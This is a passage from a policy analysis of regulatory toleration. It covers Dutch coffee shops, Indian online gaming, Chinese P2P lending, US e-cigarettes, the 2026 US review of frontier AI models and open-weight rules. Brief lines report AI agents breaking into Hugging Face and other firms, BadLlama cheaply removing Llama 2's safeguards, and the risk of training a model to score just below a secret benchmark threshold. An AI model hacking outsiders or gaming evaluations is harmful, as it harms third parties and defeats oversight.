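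The authorities tightened the rules even after the trade had grown. In 1994 they set the minimum age at 18 and cut the largest permitted sale to its present limit. Each shop needs a licence from the mayor, and mayors have used that power to close shops. The neighbouring towns of Bergen op Zoom and Roosendaal closed all eight of theirs after a policy change in 2008, and Rotterdam closed 16 in 2009 because they were too near schools. At the end of 2024 there were 563 shops, about half the 1995 number, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter from the justice minister to parliament. Officials recorded only 38 breaches of the conditions in 2023 and 2024 combined, 20 of them for keeping too much cannabis in stock.

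The Netherlands lets shops sell cannabis and keep up to 500 grams in stock, but nobody may legally supply them. Dutch policymakers in the 1970s would have preferred legalization but thought that United Nations drug treaties ruled it out. They expected the treaties to loosen and thought the country was too small to interest international traffickers. They were wrong on both counts, and large-scale illegal growing developed inside the country from the 1980s. *Coffee Shops and Compromise* (Grund and Breeksema, 2013) concludes that any country regulating cannabis should cover the whole chain from production to consumption. It also cites an estimate that the shops bring in about €400 million a year in tax, even though producing the cannabis was a crime.

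Toleration created an organized interest in favor of more regulation. Dutch mayors had to deal with illegal plantations in their towns, and by 2015, 59 of the 103 municipalities with coffee shops had signed a call for regulated growing. Justice ministers repeatedly refused, citing the drug treaties, but the government agreed to a trial in 2017. Ten licensed growers now supply the coffee shops in ten municipalities. Since 7 April 2025 those shops have been allowed to sell only regulated cannabis, with a grace period for hashish until that September. Ten other municipalities keep the old system for comparison.

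The first evaluation, *Onderzoek Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen* by Mennes, Hoorens and colleagues, came out in September 2026. It draws on interviews with 85 people involved, surveys of 865 customers and 441 people who live or work near the shops, and a comparison of the menus of 134 shops. Since the baseline survey, the average price of marijuana had fallen more in the trial municipalities than in the others, while hashish had become more expensive. Customers bought more marijuana per visit but did not use it more often. The study found no clear effect on health or safety. These are early indications, because the data cover only about the first three months of the full trial and the municipalities were not chosen at random.

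The trial has already produced information that 49 years of ordinary toleration did not. Registration of each batch lets officials follow cannabis from grower to shop. They also found that Dutch growers struggled to replace Moroccan hashish. The amount of hashish bought per illegal purchase rose in the trial municipalities and fell in the others, which may reflect that early shortage. But Mennes and colleagues report that uncertainty about what follows the trial may make participants less willing to invest in buildings and staff, and the justice ministry wrote in a 2025 letter that some municipalities had postponed decisions while they waited for the results.

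It is much less certain that the results will decide the law. In March 2026 the justice minister, David van Weel, told members of parliament that researchers had a long list of measures for judging success, and that in 2029 they would have to choose between a follow-up and a phase-out. A member of the small ChristenUnie party urged colleagues to back an amendment that would end the trial at once, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), the lower house's record of the debate. In September the cabinet said it had set no performance targets because they would not do justice to the trial's complexity (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie bij onderzoek 'Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen'*, 2026). Without targets, a future cabinet could read almost any result as support for its own policy.

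### Indian online gaming

For years, Indian companies offered rummy, poker and fantasy cricket for money with no national law on whether this was legal. Courts had long distinguished games of skill from gambling, but states disagreed about how to treat skill games. Nagaland, Sikkim and Meghalaya licensed them online, while Tamil Nadu and Karnataka tried to ban games played for stakes. In April 2023 the information technology ministry issued rules under which industry bodies would certify acceptable games, but it never approved such a body, so certification never began.

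Meanwhile, the government raised the tax from 18 percent of companies' fees to 28 percent of the full amount players deposited, starting on 1 October 2023. If a player deposits 100 rupees and the company keeps 10, the tax rises from 1.80 rupees to 28, nearly three times what the company earns. Tax revenue rose about fivefold, to 69 billion rupees (roughly $800 million) in six months, according to the finance minister.

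The companies had good reason to think that this protected them. In August 2025 three industry associations wrote to the home minister that the sector earned 310 billion rupees a year, paid 200 billion in taxes and supported 200,000 jobs. One company, Dream11, sponsored the national cricket team. Parliament still passed a ban on all online money games, whether of skill or chance, on 21 August, one day after the government introduced the bill. Companies shut their money games within days, although the law did not take effect until 1 May 2026, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*.

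Ministers justified the ban with an estimate that 450 million people lost about 200 billion rupees a year on these games. Both the industry's figures and the government's are hard to check, and each side had a reason to choose large ones. *SC flags need for three judge bench* (Fazal, 2025) reports that the government told the Supreme Court the sector had caused social and economic harm by expanding rapidly without a statutory framework. The government could have provided that framework at any time, and its 2023 rules were a start. Years of toleration had given it harms to cite in favour of a ban.

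Paying tax also did not give the companies a legal claim, just as it does not give India's crypto traders one. In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the state bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, holding that the constitutional freedom to trade does not cover betting on games of skill. In October it dismissed requests to reconsider, according to Tupikova's *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (2026). The challenge to the national ban was still pending in late November.

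The court also let the state collect tax for the years before October 2023. It revived a demand for more than 210 billion rupees from one company, Gameskraft, according to Outlook Respawn's *Supreme Court to Hear Online Gaming Ban Petitions on Nov 4*. In October 2026 officials cut that demand and two other large ones by 75 percent after recalculating them based on deposits (Tupikova (2026), in *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%*). A player can bet the same deposit several times, so a tax on deposits comes to less than a tax on every bet. The companies still owe money on a business they may no longer run.

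### Chinese peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer lending platforms are websites that match lenders with borrowers. They multiplied in China after 2007 because small firms had trouble getting bank loans and savers wanted higher returns than banks paid. The platforms needed no banking licence, so the banking regulator received no regular reports from them. Many went beyond matching customers and pooled savers' money, promised fixed returns and lent the money as they liked. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s P2P ‘financial refugees’ face never ending wait*, Ezubao, the best-known fraud, took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people. It collapsed around the end of 2015.

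In August 2016 the authorities banned platforms from taking deposits, pooling assets and guaranteeing lenders' money. Fortune (2016) put the sector at $60 billion, or about 400 billion yuan. Regulators gave platforms a year to comply, then extended the deadline. By June 2018 outstanding loans had reached 1.3 trillion yuan, according to Han (2019), in *China's Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the industry kept growing after the rules meant to restrain it. Savers had little way of knowing which platforms were complying.

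Hundreds of Chinese peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms failed in the summer of 2018. In November 2019 regulators gave compliant platforms two years to become small-loan companies (FinTech Futures' *China culls almost 6,000 P2P lenders in industry crackdown*). They shut the rest, and by mid-November 2020 none remained, down from a peak of about 5,000, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). Regulators closed the industry even though it had about 50 million investors at its height (Caixin Global, 2020). In August 2020 investors were still waiting for more than 800 billion yuan. Six months later police had recovered just over 80 billion, about a tenth, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

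Britain regulated the same business earlier, with the FCA supervising peer-to-peer lenders from April 2014, when the industry was small. One lender, Lendy, still collapsed in 2019 with about £160 million of loans outstanding, and most of the large platforms later stopped taking money from ordinary savers. Early rules therefore neither kept the industry alive nor prevented every failure. British losses were tiny compared with China's, but this was partly because the two markets differed in size and Chinese savers had few other places to invest, so the earlier rules can't explain all of the difference.

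### American e-cigarettes

The US FDA brought e-cigarettes under tobacco law in 2016. Each product needed the agency's authorization, but those already on sale could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. In August 2017 the FDA moved the main application deadline from 2018 to 2022, partly to give itself time to write clearer standards. E-cigarette use among high-school students rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 27.5 percent in 2019. In December 2018 Altria, the largest American cigarette company, paid $12.8 billion for a 35 percent stake in Juul, then the leading brand.

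The FDA learned from its own surveys that toleration was going badly, but a court ended it. Paediatricians and other health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge ruled that the agency had no power to suspend the law for so long. He set a new application deadline, which the pandemic delayed to 9 September 2020. Companies applied for about 6.5 million products, counting each flavour and strength separately, and one company accounted for about 4.5 million of them. The FDA rejected most applications quickly, and by May 2026 it had authorized 45 products, according to Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*.

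Most sellers carried on anyway, as the stem cell clinics did after their deadline. More than 6,000 kinds of e-cigarette were on sale in June 2024, most of them unauthorized, according to the GAO (2026). In November 2024 Truth Initiative, which campaigns against nicotine use, estimated that unauthorized products made up 86.3 percent of sales. That estimate counted Juul's products as unauthorized, but the FDA authorized them in 2025. Even so, disposable e-cigarettes, almost none of which are authorized, made up 57.7 percent of units sold by March 2026, according to NAQC, an association of services that help people quit. So illegal products probably still account for more than half of the market.

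The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The FDA Praises Fixing a Problem It Caused* blames the agency for approving so few products that customers turned to illegal ones. Scarcity probably played a part, but so did the FDA's choice of which products to tolerate. In January 2020 it announced that it would act first against flavoured cartridges, and it left disposables off that list. Sellers then moved to disposables, whose share of unit sales was 25.9 percent in February 2020 and has more than doubled since.

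Enforcement can work against a named brand. In 2023 the FDA acted against Esco Bars, a popular disposable e-cigarette, and by the end of the year the brand's weekly sales were about two thirds below those of comparable products. Enforcement is much harder against thousands of products, many of them imported under changing names. In February 2025 the attorney general also told the federal agency that polices tobacco trafficking to move staff to other work.

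### What separates the cases

The table sets out what each government had in hand when it made its decision.

| Case | Data officials collected | Deadline | Who had organized | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, California and New York | Trip records, mostly after legalization | None | Companies and customers, later drivers | Legalized, then capped in New York |
| Dutch coffee shops | Shops and breaches, but little on supply before 2025 | None for retail; the supply trial ends in 2029 | Mayors and shop owners | Retail tolerated, supply law stalled |
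| Indian online gaming | Tax receipts | None | Three industry associations | Banned |
| Chinese peer-to-peer lending | Little before 2016 | 2017, then extended | Mostly investors seeking repayment | Shut down |
| American e-cigarettes | Surveys of use, then millions of applications | 2018, moved to 2022, then to 2020 by a court | Tobacco companies, vape shops, health groups | Authorization required, but most sales lack it |

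Neither size nor tax revenue explains the results. India and China closed industries with tens or hundreds of millions of customers, while the Netherlands still tolerates 563 shops. India closed its gaming industry even though gaming companies paid heavy taxes.

Customers' attitudes explain more. Uber's passengers wanted the service to continue and could say so from inside the app. Chinese lenders wanted their savings back, and some protested in the street. Indian ministers could present players as people losing money they could not afford, and few players publicly disagreed. Pollman and Barry's strategy seems to depend on customers who would miss the product, and a company that profits mainly from its customers' losses will find it hard to win such customers. E-cigarettes fall in between, because adults who vape want them and parents of teenagers do not.

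The powers that a government had already used also mattered. Dutch mayors issued licences and New York held trip records and issued permits, so both could tighten the terms gradually. India had neither licences nor certified games at national level, and China did not license its platforms. When the harm became a scandal, both governments had few options between doing nothing and closing the industry. A government that tolerates an activity on written conditions, and checks compliance, is therefore more likely to have milder options than a ban later.

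A ban's effect also depends on how easily regulators can enforce it against sellers. Indian gaming companies were well-known and depended on banks and payment companies, which the 2025 law barred from serving them. The FDA has to enforce its clear ban against thousands of small importers and shops, so a large illegal market remains.

These explanations come from five cases whose results were already known, and with so few cases, other explanations fit nearly as well. For example, India's government had a parliamentary majority and a popular cause, and China's government could close an industry without court approval.

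### What could settle it

American ride-hailing laws offer the best chance of a comparison, because most states passed one between 2014 and 2017. Researchers could record how many drivers each state had when its law passed, and score the law's requirements for insurance, background checks and data reporting. If states that waited until they had more drivers passed weaker laws than similar states that acted early, the companies' growth probably weakened the laws. If the late laws were stricter or more detailed, legislators probably learned something by waiting. The comparison would have to account for the strength of each state's taxi industry, and for the companies' habit of lobbying hardest where they expected to win.

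The Dutch trial could test the other prediction, that officials use what they learn, but only if the cabinet writes down its criteria before the final report arrives. For example, it could state how far illegal purchases must fall, and how much cannabis use may rise, for regulated supply to continue. If a cabinet then followed those criteria against the wishes of its own coalition parties, that would be good evidence of learning. Without written criteria, the 2029 decision will mainly reflect which parties won the preceding election.

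## Closed frontier models: the unpublished review in the United States

Since the summer of 2026, the US government has reviewed the most capable closed AI models before their release. It calls the review voluntary and has not published the rules, but officials showed a framework to companies they chose. By then the Commerce Department had forced one developer to take two models offline. This is the clearest current AI example of a "voluntary" rule backed by an unstated threat.

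### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking. The White House began talks with the leading developers, who cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An early draft of the resulting executive order asked for 90 days of access to new models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed version asked for about a month. President Trump had put off an earlier signing because he feared such a policy would weaken America's lead in technology, according to Newsday (2026).

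Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would designate any model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order says that nothing in these provisions authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

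The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the government and a few favoured companies could therefore keep a model to themselves indefinitely. The order also gave no role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested models for safety. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that officials had told the centre to take down an announcement of new testing agreements soon after it appeared.

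### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order, but Reuters obtained the letter. The letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

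In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to flaws in Fable 5 and said the episode had damaged trust. By that account, the controls were a response to a particular dispute, not a general policy.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter from Lutnick described by the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Other developers could learn little from this about what their models would have to do to pass.

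### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had requested the limited start and that the company had told officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

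The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, and the model came out the next day. Google announced on 21 July that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### A framework for selected readers

On 4 August officials showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most public information about it comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a review is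 likely to lengthen a developer's schedule rather than overlap with its work.

The order, the framework and what officials have actually done differ on basic points.

| Question | Published order | Framework, from press accounts | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed, state of the art and a national security risk, all loosely defined | Top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
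| Who is in charge? | NSA director designates models | Officials from various parts of the administration | Commerce Department manages reviews |
| How long? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | 30 days before release | 13 days of limited release for GPT-5.6 |
| Who gets early access? | Undefined "trusted partners" | Still unclear | About 20 companies for GPT-5.6 |

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It had apparently still not been published by early December.

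The administration has instead added more informal commitments. In late September, six AI companies and the president signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

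In October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By early December it had nonetheless given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline.

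### The government's reasons

Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, argues that a law would go out of date almost at once. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst approach would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and then regulate on that basis. Kupor's argument is close to Wu's defence of agency threats in fast-changing industries. It has some support, since officials produced a framework about two months after the order, whereas most measures in one of the bills now before Congress would take 18 months to come into effect.

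Secrecy is also well justified for part of the framework. A published cyber benchmark could show foreign intelligence services what American officials test for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. These risks don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or how officials choose trusted partners. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and in August Forlini could not establish why the administration was withholding the rest.

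Finally, a voluntary review needs no act of Congress. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory one without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have blocked it. The June controls did rest on a statute. Congress has given the Commerce Department wide powers over exports and exempted most decisions made under them from ordinary judicial review. So the voluntary review operates alongside a compulsory power that companies have little chance of challenging in court.

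Disagreement inside the administration may explain some of the vagueness, as it may in India. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, encouraged some oversight, while others, including the Pentagon's Emil Michael, worried that it would slow development or reduce competition. But keeping the framework unpublished looks like a choice, since officials finished it and briefed companies on it. A stalemate would more likely have left the government with no framework.

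### Critics from different sides

Critics of the secrecy come from opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable AI rules, said a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Both comments appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

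On 9 September the two organisations and 26 others, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some portions may have to stay secret.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the longest case against the review. The liberal think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same unwritten power to hold back one company's model and clear a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

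Small laboratories outside the framework avoid the review, which could help them catch up. But they told Nolan they worried that customers might prefer closed models that the government seemed to have approved. They also can't tell whether one of their models will count as state of the art next year. One law firm advised approaching the agencies early and seeking trusted-partner status, which is easier for a company with a Washington office.

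### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs approval before it sells and faces a penalty for selling without it. OpenAI waited for clearance, and Anthropic's experience showed what a penalty could look like. But the government imposed the June controls before the framework existed, and officials tied them to a dispute over security flaws. No developer is known to have refused a review outright, so it is unclear whether refusal would bring a penalty.

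A rough calculation shows why developers might cooperate anyway. OpenAI's limited release lasted 13 days and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18. Suppose a day offline costs a company three times as much as a day of limited release, because customers have already built the model into their work. Cooperating then costs less than refusing if the chance of a shutdown after refusing is above 13 / (18 × 3), or about 24 percent. OpenAI could not have known on 26 June that Anthropic's shutdown would end so soon. If it had feared a 90-day shutdown, a chance of about 5 percent would have been enough. The three-to-one ratio is a guess, but a company can reasonably comply with a request even if it thinks officials probably won't enforce it.

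This arrangement is in some ways worse for a developer than a licence. An applicant for an ordinary licence usually knows the test and can appeal a refusal, whereas Executive Order 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court and the framework does not clearly define its main terms. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, though it is less certain that the government could stop a determined company from publishing a model.

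### Investment

The theory of waiting suggests that investors should care most about how bad the worst case is. If a model keeps its lead for six months, an 18-day shutdown uses up about a tenth of that time and a 30-day review about a sixth. Investors can tolerate losses of that size. The order does not rule out an indefinite period with trusted partners, which would be much worse.

There is no good measure yet of how investors reacted. In the week of the August meeting, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start an AI company with seed money from several investors, including Google's parent, Alphabet. That shows only that famous founders could still raise some money. A useful study would compare the terms investors offered closed-model developers before and after 12 June with those they offered AI companies the government was unlikely to review.

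### Release abroad

In most of the earlier cases, the worry was that unclear rules would drive an activity out of the country. Here the government used its power to stop foreigners from using an American product. Moving a launch to London would not help an American developer much, because US export controls generally still apply to American technology abroad. Foreign users can switch products more easily. Someone in Paris who lost access to Fable 5 in June could turn to a Chinese open-weight model, though there are no public figures on how many did.

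The controls also gave foreign customers a reason to doubt that an American model would stay available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If companies build those checks, a future order could cut off foreign users without affecting American ones, which would make such an order easier for the government to issue.

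Britain's AI Security Institute had access soon afterwards and tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in July. No leading American developer is known to have moved its headquarters or staff because of the review, but half a year is too short to judge, because moving a company with thousands of employees takes longer.

### Disclosure

Officials probably see more than they used to. Three leading developers have given the government models to review, and the task force is building a system for early warnings of hacks and other failures. The public has also learned of serious incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar breaches. Unwritten control did not stop these disclosures, but the companies had little hope of hiding attacks on outsiders, who might have gone public themselves.

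In October the task force warned firms that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", evidently because it thought they were reporting too slowly. Developers may still hold back reports, as American pilots did with the FAA, because Michael, who is building the reporting system, also helps lead the task force that issued the warning. A developer that reports a near miss may fear receiving a letter like Lutnick's. If officials published the number and type of reports each quarter, it would be easier to judge whether this fear discourages reporting.

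### Pressure for a statute

Demand for legislation has been strong during the review, including from the companies under review. In June Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the same month. Just Security suspects that large firms with good access to the White House gain more from discretion than from legislation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public requests suggest otherwise, though a mandatory system they helped design could also protect their position.

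Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills that were under consideration by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | How it would work |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release; independent organisations check the models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations check the models; no binding federal safety standards |
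| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies and test models before internal or public use; developers are liable for some unintended actions |

Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Informal practice may therefore be supplying a model for law, as the Dutch coffee-shop criteria did. But Congress can copy only the parts of that practice it can see. The September coalition asked for the text for this reason, arguing that lawmakers needed the whole framework while they worked on binding rules.

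The effect of the secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of the summer's hacking incidents, which would have prompted bills under any kind of review. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE draft had sponsors from both parties, and none had become law. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version.

The next few months will provide better evidence. The auditor deadline is 31 December, Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the task force's 120 days end around 12 February 2027. If a developer hires no auditor, or releases a powerful model without offering it for review, the government's response will show whether the scheme is voluntary. If every developer continues to comply, outsiders will still not know whether the companies agree with the review or are afraid to refuse it.

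## Open-weight models

The American review of new frontier models leaves out any model whose developer publishes the weights, even though nobody can recall weights once they are public. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient of openness, from models only their developer can use to models anyone may download under various licences. Few developers also share the training data and code that many people think true open source requires.

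### American advice to watch and wait

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and keep the ability to act. This was close to written toleration, since the agency published its position and reasons, but it set no date for a new decision.

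Later policy also spared open models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. American export rules also exclude most published software, so the power the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 applies much more readily to closed models.

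The framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August 2026 states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. This does not rule out restrictions in the weeks before release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said at the same briefings that they might extend the review to open-weight models. Developers who start training an open model now therefore can't tell whether they will have to offer it for review.

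A separate dispute concerns Chinese models. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, set off an argument over whether to ban them. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) links Washington's concern to the wider use of Chinese models abroad. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model with Nvidia chips in violation of US export controls.

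American companies wrote a letter opposing early limits on open models. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) also argued against a ban, because developers elsewhere would keep using the models and only American researchers would lose them. Its best example was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents that same month. Washington had apparently imposed no general ban by early December, but a company that builds a product on Chinese weights still risks one.

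### Where the European exemption ends

The EU has settled more of these questions by statute. Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

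The EU AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, though protection against theft serves little purpose once the weights are public.

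Guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 also narrow what counts as a free licence, excluding any that bars commercial use or requires large users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence fails this test because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Kimi K3's licence probably fails too, since Moonshot requires commercial licences for large-scale use, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

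Under the same guidelines, someone who retrains a model becomes legally responsible as a developer only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining rarely reaches this threshold. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the threshold at about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Retraining it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold.

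Very small changes can remove a model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Under the guidelines, someone who does this does not become the model's developer, and Meta is responsible only for the version it released. Criminal law still applies, as do the Act's separate duties on anyone who puts the altered model into a high-risk product, but nobody has a duty to test the altered model itself. The Commission needed some threshold, because otherwise every hobbyist who adapts a model would have to produce the same paperwork as a large company.

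### Meta's refusal in 2024

In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. The next month Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, saying that European regulation was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave no rights over the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use other firms' products that contained those versions, and could download the text-only ones.

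The dispute was mainly over how the data protection regulation, in force since 2018, applied to AI training, so this is a fair example of unclear law delaying a release. Part of that doubt went away in May 2025, when Meta began training on the posts after adjusting its plans for the Irish regulator and winning a court case in Germany. But the licence for Llama 4, released a month earlier, had again excluded Europeans, and in July Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, citing legal uncertainty.

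European law does not fully explain Meta's decisions, because the company was becoming more cautious about open models everywhere. At the end of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. The exclusion probably lost Meta some users but did little harm to European developers, who in September 2024 could get open image-reading models from the French company Mistral and from Alibaba.

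### China's public praise and private talks

Chinese officials had no published rule on releasing weights abroad until October 2026. In July, President Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against treating this as a final decision, because the same speech called for "security and controllability" and the phrase about openness dates back to a 2017 plan. He thinks Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and other leading models by legal or informal means, and so must have judged the risk acceptable. On his account, Beijing tolerated the releases in the strict sense, since it had the power to stop them.

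Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms that check users' identities. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is more likely to change Beijing's mind.

Meanwhile, the commerce ministry was holding closed-door meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the start-up behind GLM-5.2. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, which might apply only to future ones. In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed a stricter system. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools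 and pass a security review for more advanced ones, while the most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or restricted to China. Later in July, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that new controls might appear in the next revision of China's export catalogue.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The ministries asked for comments by 15 November, but a temporary registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register before they transfer any listed technology abroad, including transfers already under way.

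The duty covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put a foreign party in control of the technology. It excludes technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Future open releases would get an automatic licence, which the ministry's question-and-answer text, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (ifeng, 2026), describes as export on filing.

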